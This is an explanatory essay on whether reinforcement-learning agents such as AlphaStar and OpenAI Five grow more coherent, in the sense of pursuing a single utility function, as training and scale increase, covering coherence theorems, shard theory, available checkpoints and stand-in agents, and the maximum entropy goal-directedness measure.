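# Testing whether training and scale make reinforcement-learning agents such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five more coherent

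## The claim under test and the dispute behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. It has produced agents that beat expert human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and AI companies now use it to train language models for long tasks. People who study the risks of AI disagree about what happens to such an agent as it trains longer or its builders make it larger. Some expect it to increasingly pursue a single fixed goal in everything it does. Others expect it to collect more and better habits, each tied to certain situations, with no single goal behind them. Several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe assume an agent with a single goal.

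DragonGod (2023) attacked that assumption in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The pseudonymous author labelled the post “low confidence speculation”. Besides making arguments, DragonGod asked for experiments on whether systems grow more coherent with training, and for a look inside two agents, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

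### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, an agent receives some information about its surroundings, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. The designers write a reward function that sets this number. In a board game, it might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. After each batch of experience, a learning algorithm changes those parameters slightly to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely in similar situations.

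Many actions pay off late, if at all, so the algorithm has to weigh reward now against reward later. The usual method is discounting. The designers choose a number γ (gamma) a little below 1, and the algorithm works to raise the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps further off counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and one 1,000 steps further off for almost nothing. With γ = 0.999, the 37 per cent mark moves out to 1,000 steps. The choice of γ therefore limits how far ahead training favours planning, and an agent that looks short-sighted may simply have had a low γ.

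In self-play, an agent learns a two-sided game by playing against copies of itself, often including older ones, so its opponents improve at the same rate it does. When one copy exploits a weakness in another, the other loses games, and those losses provide a training signal for removing the weakness.

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the game's Grandmaster league in 2019, placing above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. OpenAI Five, a team of five neural-network players that OpenAI trained for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

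An agent does not necessarily want what its reward function rewards. The learning algorithm uses the reward to change the network's parameters, and once training stops, the network goes on choosing actions without it. If every training maze has a lamp above its exit, a policy of heading for the exit earns the same reward as a policy of heading for the lamp, or a long list of turns that happens to work in those mazes. The reward alone cannot determine which of these the agent learns, so finding out requires watching the agent in a maze where the lamp is away from the exit.

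### Strong coherence and the two requests

DragonGod defines strong coherence twice. Informally, a strongly coherent system has “immutable terminal goals”: it pursues them for their own sake and they never change. The semi-formal definition comes from decision theory, where a utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. A system is strongly coherent if maximising the expected value of “a single fixed utility function over states” describes its decisions well, at least as an approximation. In symbols, the system in situation s takes the action

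a* = argmaxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, U(s′) is the utility of s′, the sum runs over all the states that could result, and "argmax" means the action with the highest total. An action with a 60 per cent chance of a state worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of a state worth 0 has an expected value of 6, so the agent would instead choose an action certain to lead to a state worth 7.

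This standard is demanding because U has to be the same function in every situation. An agent falls short of it if it plays for territory in one part of the map and for kills in another, and no overall aim explains the switch. U also ranks states of the world rather than actions or whole histories, and much of the dispute is about that restriction. The word “approximation” allows for degrees. DragonGod accepts in the comments that goal-directedness can be defined as a spectrum, and objects only that the pure maximiser at its far end is an unnatural form for intelligent systems to take.

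Two of the post's requests are empirical. DragonGod wants experiments in which systems “actually become more coherent” with longer training, greater size or some other boost to their abilities. DragonGod also wants “mechanistic interpretability analysis of sophisticated RL agents”, such as AlphaStar, OpenAI Five or replications of them, to investigate how coherent they are. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internal activity how it arrives at its outputs. The other two requests in the passage are more theoretical. DragonGod asks for research into which environments and objectives select for coherence, and to what degree, and asks advocates of strong coherence to explain why humans, animals and today's large models do not already have it.

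### The coherence argument

The case for expecting strong coherence starts from results in decision theory, above all a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms on which it rests:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one as much as the other.
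- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z beats Y, and some other mixture of X and Z loses to Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms, so defenders of the argument use the money pump to supply a reason.

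The standard example concerns travel. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) takes it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. An agent prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and it will pay $50 to act on each preference. It starts in San Francisco and pays $50 to go to San Jose, another $50 to go to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. It is back where it began with $150 less, and since its preferences have not changed, it will set off again. No utility function over the three cities fits these choices, because San Jose would need a higher number than San Francisco, Berkeley a higher number than San Jose, and San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley. Decision theorists call the round trip a dominated strategy because, by its own standards, the agent would have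 done better to stay at home.

In the passage that Ngo quotes, Yudkowsky argues that if an optimisation process is strong and general enough, it should eliminate losses of this kind, because they take little computation to calculate. Humans should then be unable to predict any violation of coherence by the resulting AI agent. He does not claim that the agent would be perfectly coherent.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, turned this into a claim about pressure. She argues that incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage, which can push AI systems towards coherence by three routes: the agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces it (deliberate design, or selection for success) may favour coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She then argues that this pressure favours goals of a recognisable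 sort. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat will not get far in either direction. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort introducing and reversing policies. Either group would have more effect in some direction if its conflict were removed. She does not expect the reform to produce bizarre goals. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve, and unlikely to develop an unrelated goal such as riding a dolphin.

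AlphaStar and OpenAI Five cannot inspect and rewrite their own preferences. If pressure toward coherence reached them, it came through selection during training and competition in self-play. Grace worked through self-reform. She expected these other two routes to be similar but said she had not thought them through.

### Three objections and the replies to them

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the critic to whom Grace was replying, argues that the coherence theorems prove less than the people who use them think. His reasoning, as set out in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence rules out no behaviour, and an agent can be coherent without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. He says the coherence argument needs an extra premise, that the agent cares about outcomes,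 which no theorem provides.

Grace makes two replies. First, Shah's point concerns what is logically possible, whereas forecasts concern what is probable, and a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling out the rest. Second, looking coherent from outside is not enough. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer can always invent a utility function that makes these choices ideal. But if the program's internal preferences are simply for a membership, a better membership and money, and it weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and still faces pressure to change.

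If she is right, one cannot tell from a record of an agent's moves whether it is coherent, and the test has to look inside the network, as DragonGod asked. But it is hard to know what to look for. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that she never says what an internal preference is, except in a footnote where she falls back on behaviour. He compared expected utility to the "health points" of a video-game character, which are related to health but would be little use to someone designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system that really helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody could yet define damage.

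Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* offers a more practical reply to Shah. It grants that the objection is technically sound but proposes to count a utility function as a real description of a system only when it predicts the system's behaviour more efficiently than a mechanical account would. A function that merely lists whatever the agent did is no more efficient, so it doesn't count. Other defenders of the coherence argument say that training supplies Shah's missing premise. If the reward depends on how an episode turns out, a policy that wanders in circles scores badly and the learning algorithm eliminates it. That is plausible, but it turns the argument into a claim about what particular training processes do, and evidence from trained agents can count against that claim.

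Ngo's objection starts from the meaning of "outcome". The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns observed behaviour over time. Connecting the two requires specifying what the agent's preferences are about, and Ngo considers two options. If they are about entire histories of the world, no behaviour can count as incoherent, because the traveller may simply like round trips. If they are about momentary states, the circular journey looks incoherent, but so do many sensible aims, such as writing a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world in any one year shows whether that has happened. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, since it is older and has new memories, and the axioms allow it to care about those differences. Ngo concluded that formal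 coherence was a poor guide to real behaviour and that "goal-directedness", though openly subjective, would serve better. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, but he stood by his overall argument.

A reader of Ngo's post proposed a fix, which is to group histories together whenever no optimisation process in the world is likely to distinguish between them, and to define preferences over the groups. An agent then can't count as wanting one exact sequence of pointless twitches, because nothing selects for that sequence. The definition becomes less general, since someone has to specify what the relevant processes select for, but this is comparatively easy for a game-playing agent because the rules define winning and losing and the designers have written down everything that earns reward. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024)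 builds in a similar restriction from the start. Its agent moves through a world in which each action has one certain result, and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. A match that ends in a win or a loss is close to that setting, but a human life is not. Without further argument, a result from StarCraft would be weak evidence about agents whose tasks have no fixed end.

Thornley writes that people who appeal to the theorems usually claim that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, but none of the theorems they cite establishes this. He objects to the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar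 would make it prefer the egg. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists despite the extra dollar a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent an agent with such gaps.

An agent with this gap can avoid being money-pumped by following a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent holds the egg and swaps it for the album, which it does not like less. Without the policy, it might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which it does not like less than the album, and so lose a dollar for nothing. With the policy, it keeps the album, because it has already turned down the egg, which it prefers to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that following this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can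 reason backwards from the last of them.

Shah replied with a small theorem. Let A(x, y) be the sum an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, and suppose that no round trip ever has a positive total price. Then if the agent would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, it must demand payment to go from z back to x, since otherwise the loop would cost it money. The traveller that makes three payments of $50 breaks this rule. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it was not the kind at issue, because it rules out cycles but falls well short of expected-utility maximisation. Shah noted that it also assumes completeness, since A has a value for every pair of worlds. Another critic, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that by the same standard there would be no impossibility theorems about voting, since Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions. By the end,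 Shah thought that he and Thornley agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious error.

Another reply is that real agents do not know in advance which trades they will meet. A StarCraft player, for example, does not know its opponent's next attack. Thornley partly anticipated this, saying that a loss caused by ignorance need not indicate any defect in the preferences. Either way, an agent could avoid every obvious waste of resources and win often while its preferences had gaps that no single utility function could represent. Efficient play alone is therefore weak evidence of strong coherence. It would be more telling to test whether small improvements to one option reliably tip a previously balanced choice.

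### Shard theory

The alternative in DragonGod's post is shard theory, not a claim that trained systems are random or aimless. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) developed the theory to explain how learning systems come to have values. Its central claims are that values are contextual influences on decisions, called "shards," and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens them.

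The usual illustration is a baby's liking for juice. The baby happens to drink some juice, and its brain registers a reward, which strengthens the habit of grabbing and drinking juice in front of it. Later the baby turns round, finds juice behind it and drinks, which strengthens the habit of turning round when juice is behind it. Over many repetitions, these habits become tied to the baby's picture of its surroundings, and some come to influence crude plans. The baby acquires a juice shard that is active in some situations and inactive in others, rather than a number for every state of the world. It also has shards for company, play and so on, and each shard pushes the baby toward plans that led to its own kind of reward in the past.

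DragonGod cites mammals as evidence. Fear, play, friendship and love plausibly arose because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet humans value friendship for itself and not as a means to more descendants. The example shows that selection for one thing can produce creatures that care about several other things instead. It is less clear whether this tells us how single-minded a game-playing agent will be, since evolution works on genes over many generations and in countless environments, while a learning algorithm adjusts a network directly, often in just one game.

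The comments under the post contain better reasons for doubt. One commenter notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, reliably wins at Go and does not "get distracted" by other things. Another argues that a mind with a fixed goal must be possible, because one can always wrap an existing mind in a loop that scores its plans and picks the best. DragonGod replies that the question is what training tends to produce, not what can exist, and that people know how to search for a sophisticated intelligent system but not how to design one by hand.

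Critics have also complained that shard theory explains little about how reflexes develop into something like a committee of negotiating agents, and at least one of its proponents concedes the gap. The theory does predict some coherence. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and its mother would get neither, so learning should suppress such behaviour. A commenter called cfoster0 argued to DragonGod that as an agent becomes more coherent, its shards stop interfering with one another, but it has no need or wish to become a utility maximiser in all respects, because that would mean changing itself in ways its existing preferences oppose.

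### What argument leaves open

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Grace says nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but she warns against reading much into this, because well-designed computers have quickly matched other products of evolution. Shah agreed in their exchange that systems with weak goals may well drift towards stronger ones. Both were unsure whether the pressure becomes substantial as soon as a system has any goals or stays weak until the system is close to a pure maximiser.

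That uncertain quantity probably depends on details that the axioms leave out: which behavior is rewarded, how much γ discounts later rewards, how varied the training situations are and how severely opponents punish waste. One of DragonGod's commenters expected that reinforcement learning, applied to language models that had first learned to predict text, would make them more coherent in the sense of sharpness, because a reward is usually much narrower and less frequent than the feedback from predicting every next word. The same commenter doubted that it would make the models less likely to work against themselves, since models that only predict text were already good at avoiding that.

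Believers in strong coherence and shard theorists should both expect an agent like OpenAI Five to dither less and waste less in familiar situations as training goes on. Their predictions differ for unfamiliar situations. If strong coherence is increasing, a single utility function inferred from some of the agent's choices should predict its other choices better at each later stage of training, even in positions it has never met. If shard theory is right, that improvement should stall or break down in unfamiliar positions, because different heuristics will control the agent's behaviour there.

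## Choosing the agents and the training checkpoints

To test whether an agent grows more coherent with training, the tester compares checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at different points in one training run. Checkpoints from separate runs are a poor substitute, because two agents that start from different random numbers can settle into different styles of play however long they train. A trend in a single run could be an accident of that run, so the tester also wants several complete runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training). To study scale, the tester wants networks of several sizes trained in the same way.

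The tester also needs a simulator that can return to a saved position. Suppose an agent breaks off an attack when enemy reinforcements arrive. To learn why, the tester returns to the moment before, removes one of the reinforcements and lets the agent choose again, many times. A recording of the match does not allow this. For agents with memory, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the tester has to save and restore the network's internal state along with the game.

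### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each control a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. OpenAI Five controls its heroes with five copies of one network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game every 0.133 seconds and returns an action, roughly 20,000 times in a match. The network does not search ahead by trying out moves. Of its 159 million parameters, 84 per cent are in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries a running state from one step to the next. Any plan lasting more than a moment would probably show up in that state, and Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict later events from it.

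Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, decide which items OpenAI Five's heroes buy, which abilities they improve and how the team's courier moves. Purchases would otherwise be a convenient record of the trade-offs a player makes, but here they reflect only the programmers' preferences, so a test of coherence has to leave them out.

The reward is also more complicated than winning. A win earns 5 points, a destroyed barracks 6, a tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death costs 1. Heroes become so powerful late in a match that late rewards would swamp early ones, so the designers multiplied everything except the reward for the result by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the time in minutes. A barracks that falls at 30 minutes is therefore worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. They also subtracted the enemy team's average from each hero's reward, and mixed the hero's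 own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The number τ is called team spirit. At 0, each hero earns reward only for itself, and at 1 all five share everything equally.

An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of victory for enough gold. A tester whose only candidate goal was winning would score that trade as incoherent, so the candidate goals have to include the shaped reward. The reward adds gold when a hero gains it and subtracts nothing when the hero spends it, so a utility function over states can match the reward only if the state includes the total gold earned so far.

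Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller-scale agent on wins and losses alone. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, a random agent scores 0, a hand-coded program scores 100, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80 per cent of the time. The agent seemed weak early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. A pair of agents, one trained on the shaped reward and one on wins and losses alone, would make a good control, since any method for inferring goals should be able to distinguish them.

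### The horizon experiments

Berner and colleagues express the discount factor γ as a horizon in game time,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon, or 37 per cent mark, comes to roughly 180 seconds.

Berner and colleagues took an agent already trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training in several branches, one at 180 seconds for comparison and the others at longer horizons. The longer the horizon, the more often the resulting agent beat the one they had started from, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains shrank at the longer horizons. They concluded that their training method could produce policies that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes away.

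That is evidence of long-range competence. The experiment measured only win rates, and an agent could win more by learning better late-game habits, without its choices fitting a single utility function any more closely. The design is still worth copying because all the branches share a starting network and differ in γ. A tester who measured their coherence could attribute a difference to the horizon much more safely than one who compared agents from separate projects.

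### Ten months of changes, and Rerun

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. OpenAI reported that by the Finals, the April match against the world champions, the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself and used 800 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day.) Berner and colleagues later estimated 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, counting only the computation that updated the network.

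Both the agent and the game changed over those ten months. In August 2018, the team doubled the width of the LSTM, which increased the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. They moved the agent through three new versions of Dota 2 and added heroes, items and observations. In December, they let the network decide when to use "buyback", which means paying gold to revive a dead hero at once. A script had made that decision until then. Over the run, they lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds and raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.

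The team called the larger changes "surgery" and performed more than twenty. Each was meant to preserve the agent's skill. When they added a new input, for example, they set its weights to zero, so the network behaved exactly as before until training changed those weights. They could not double the size of the LSTM without altering the network's behavior, so they set the new weights to random values small enough not to reduce the agent's rating noticeably.

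Suppose a tester found that one utility function described OpenAI Five better in April 2019 than in August 2018, when it lost to professionals. OpenAI credited the improvement in play to eight times more training computation, but the network had also more than tripled in size and the settings had changed. The team spirit setting, τ, might explain the result by itself. As τ rises from near 0 to 1, training shifts from rewarding each of the five heroes for its own score to rewarding them all for a shared one, so the team would look more coherent because the designers had merged its goals.

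The choice of game version causes a separate problem. Berner and colleagues rated every checkpoint in the final version of Dota 2, and they warn that this biases the ratings against earlier checkpoints, which had trained on older rules. A measure of coherence would have the same bias, since an early checkpoint may act indecisively because it never trained with some of the items. Testing each checkpoint in the version it trained on removes that handicap, but the agents then face different situations. It would be safer to compare checkpoints saved between two consecutive surgeries. The longest such stretch, measured in training steps, is the first seven weeks, though the published list of changes leaves out small adjustments to the reward.

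Rerun is a much better subject. After the Finals, Berner and colleagues trained this second agent from scratch for about two months, using only the final game and the final network design. Training took 150 petaflop/s-days, and Rerun ended up winning over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They still adjusted four settings during training, including team spirit (from 0.3 to 0.8) and the horizon (from 180 to 360 seconds), but they made the first adjustment on day 13, when Rerun's rating had already reached 210. Checkpoints from those 13 days come closer than any others in the project to differing in nothing important except training time. They cover the climb from random play to a rating well above the scripted program's. The later climb, to 258 by day 42, could reflect the new settings as well as the extra training.

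### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and see only what their own units can see. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in two phases. The network first learned to predict human players' actions from 971,000 recorded games. It then entered a league, a growing pool of agents and frozen earlier copies of them, where reinforcement learning adjusted it to win more matches. Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and nine were exploiters that looked for weaknesses in the others.

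AlphaStar's network has 139 million weights. A transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) processes the list of units, a second component processes the map, and an LSTM supplies memory. For each action, the network chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look again. These choices combine to give about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. No tester can calculate the expected utility of every action to check that AlphaStar picked the best, so any test has to compare the chosen action with a small set of alternatives.

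AlphaStar also has value functions, which estimate how a match will turn out. AlphaStar uses them only in training, and they receive the opponent's observations, so their estimates draw on information the playing agent lacks. They therefore can't serve as a ready-made utility function for that agent.

AlphaStar's main reward fits the definition of strong coherence better than OpenAI Five's. It is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. But training also penalised the agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, and in some games it rewarded the main agents for following a building order or choice of units taken from a human match. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical to good performance. If AlphaStar relies on contextual heuristics, some of them may be human habits that the penalty preserved, so it would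 be wrong to conclude that reinforcement learning alone produces heuristics.

Vinyals and colleagues tested three checkpoints against people on the game's official server. The imitation agent ranked above 84 per cent of players, the agent from day 27 of the league was in the top 0.5 per cent, and the final agent was in the top 0.15 per cent on average. The imitation agent had no reinforcement learning, so only the last two differ mainly in how long they trained. The league also created almost 900 frozen players. The useful checkpoints among these are the successive copies of a single main agent, because training never reset the main agents but sometimes reset the exploiters to the imitation network. DeepMind (2019) noted that the league began only with imitation agents and took nothing from previous experiments. But there was only one league, and its three main agents played different races,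 so they are not repeats of the same run.

### What outsiders can run

Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has released its agent's trained weights. OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in April 2019 and retired it as a competitor. Only the technical paper and recordings of matches remain. DeepMind published recordings, outlines of its algorithms and a detailed description of the network. A later software package, DeepMind's *AlphaStar*, adds working code for the network designs and for training on recorded human games. Its developers say that it contains no code for online reinforcement learning, and in November 2024 its page listed no releases. Outsiders can therefore rebuild AlphaStar's imitation phase, but they would have to write the code for the league phase themselves, which is the phase that might have made the agent more coherent.

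The AlphaStar recordings include matches by all three tested checkpoints, so researchers could roughly compare behaviour at different stages of training without the weights. The comparison would be seriously flawed, because the server matches players of similar strength, so the stronger checkpoints faced stronger people and different game positions. Nobody has published a comparison of coherence across the checkpoints of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

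### Stand-ins

DragonGod's request allowed for replications. Other agents offer better access, but at some cost in realism.

| Agent | Trained weights | Series of checkpoints | Game | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Not public | Not public | Long, hidden information | No |
| AlphaStar | Not public | Not public | Long, hidden information | No |
| DI-star | Public | None listed, but training code is public | Long, hidden information, one race | No |
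| AlphaStar Unplugged | Outsiders train their own | Outsiders save their own | Long, hidden information | Mostly no |
| KataGo | Public | Public | Go, everything visible | Yes, can be switched off |
| Leela Chess Zero | Public | Public | Chess, everything visible | Yes, can be switched off |
| Sokoban and maze agents | Public for some | Cheap to produce | Short puzzles, usually all visible | No |

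DI-star comes closest to AlphaStar. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the developers offer one model trained on human games and several trained further with reinforcement learning. They rate the first at the level of StarCraft's Diamond league and the default reinforcement-learning model at Master or Grandmaster. SenseTime, the company behind DI-star, quotes its head of research as saying that the agent rivalled professionals after five weeks of training. The models play only one race, the Zerg, and only against Zerg opponents. The developers fixed the game at an old version, 4.10.0, because a patch in March 2022 badly affected the models' performance. The project has seen little recent work, and Good First Issue's *DI star* dates the last code change to March 2025.

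The released models allow a comparison before and after reinforcement learning, but not during it. To fill this gap, a tester could start from the imitation model, run the public training code with several seeds and save checkpoints along the way. The developers provide a guide to training on a single PC, although such a run would be far smaller than AlphaStar's. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes another league-trained StarCraft agent, built by researchers at Tencent, and also presents it as open-source.

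*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for training StarCraft agents entirely from recorded human games. It uses about 1.4 million matches, or more than 30 years of play, and its best agents won 90 per cent of games against DeepMind's earlier imitation agent. These agents never learn from their own matches, so losing cannot train them out of wasteful play, and the pressure that Grace described can affect them only through the human games they learn from. Most of them also lack memory, so they carry no internal state from one step to the next in which a tester could look for a plan. Their unusual advantage is that a tester can vary their competence without retraining them, because the network receives the rating of the player it is imitating during training, and raising or lowering that number afterwards makes the agent play better or worse.

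KataGo, for Go, and Leela Chess Zero, for chess, are free programs modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both projects publish long series of networks in several sizes, and their simulators are easy to reset because a board position fits in a line of text. However, both programs normally play by search, exploring possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions, and choosing the move that comes out best. Programmers wrote that procedure, so much of the full program's consistency comes from them rather than from training. Switching the search off leaves a bare network that chooses moves directly, as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five do. But the bare network is a weaker player, and it learned mainly by copying the moves that the search ranked highest and predicting who would win. If it became more coherent, that might only mean it had become better at copying a coherent procedure.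 Both projects have also changed network designs and settings over the years, so testers have to choose checkpoints as carefully as they would with OpenAI Five.

The smallest stand-ins solve mazes or play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. A university group can train dozens of these agents with different seeds and sizes, save every checkpoint and alter a level one square at a time. Mistakes in Sokoban are easy to identify because a box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out. But a puzzle takes perhaps a hundred moves and has no opponent, and the agent can usually see the whole level. It never has to choose between scouting and attacking, or keep to a plan for ten minutes while the enemy is out of sight. Separate habits would be most likely to conflict in those situations. A single goal may fit a Sokoban agent well only because the puzzle offers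 little else to pursue. Small agents are therefore best for developing the measurements and learning how much results vary between seeds, before paying for the same test on DI-star.

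## Measuring how well a single goal predicts behaviour

Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If an agent walks its scout in circles for a whole match, a tester can define a function that assigns 1 to any match in which the scout walks in exactly those circles and 0 to all others. A measure of coherence that allows such functions will give every checkpoint the maximum score, even one that acts at random.

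A useful measure has to exclude such functions. A tester can write a short list of candidate goals before watching the agent or, in line with Fernandez's reply to Shah, allow many functions but penalise complex ones. A tester can also define utility only over states of the game, leaving out the agent's own actions. This works as long as the description of a state does not also record those actions. If it includes the scout's whole path so far, the circles count as an achievement again. Because of OpenAI Five's reward, the tester already has to include total gold earned in the state, and every such addition makes it easier to fit a function to whatever the agent did.

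### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) leave out an agent's actions and calculate how well a goal predicts them. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the goal predicts the actions than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

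A goal alone predicts nothing definite, because a clumsy agent and a skilled one can have the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a family of predicted policies, one for each average utility an agent could achieve. At each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, which means the most random one that still achieves that average, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

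π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_b exp(β · E[U | b, s])

Here E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the better actions take up more of the probability, and in the limit only the best remain. The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is the score of whichever β predicts best:

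MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log (1/|A|) ) ]

where a_t is the action at step t, |A| is the number of available actions, and E_π is an average over the agent's own play. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In their example, a mouse can tell whether cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With β set to log 2, or about 0.69, the predicted mouse also succeeds 80 per cent of the time, since exp(0.69) is 2, exp(−0.69) is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The average log-probability of the real mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

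If a later checkpoint of the same mouse reaches the cheese 95 per cent of the time, the average log-probability rises to −0.20 and MEG to about 0.49, more than two and a half times the earlier score. Both mice pursue only cheese, but the later one makes fewer mistakes, perhaps because it has a better sense of smell. Growing skill alone will therefore raise MEG during training, and a tester has to correct for it. One way is to compare an agent's performance with the best its capabilities allow, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) does for language models.

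MEG can also miss the pattern that shard theory predicts. A mouse might reach cheese on its left 95 per cent of the time but cheese on its right only 65 per cent. Its average is 80 per cent, and its MEG for cheese is 0.19, the same as for the mouse that treats both sides alike. If the tester lets utility depend on the side as well as the cheese, the score rises to 0.27, because the utility function can now assign a higher value to cheese on the left. But the tester has then relabelled a habit tied to one situation as part of a single goal. Much of the dispute is therefore settled when the tester chooses what utility may depend on, before measuring anything.

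### Longer sequences and unknown goals

When an agent makes many decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues replace E[U | a, s] with a quantity Q, which they calculate backwards from the last step:

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β · Q_{t+1}(s′, b)) ]

U_t is the utility received at step t, and s′ is the next state. The term after U_t is the worth of that next state to a player who will go on choosing with the same β. The procedure for finding the best β is then:

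1. Guess a value of β.
2. Calculate Q backwards through the game and turn it into a predicted policy, as in the single decision.
3. Compare the average utility that the real agent earns with the average that the predicted policy earns.
4. Raise β if the real agent earns more, and lower it if the real agent earns less.
5. Repeat until the two averages match, and calculate the score.

Prediction accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search for the best β cannot get stuck on a worse value. If the tester does not know the agent's goal, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights along with β. That search can get stuck on a utility function that predicts less accurately than the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on the agent's true score.

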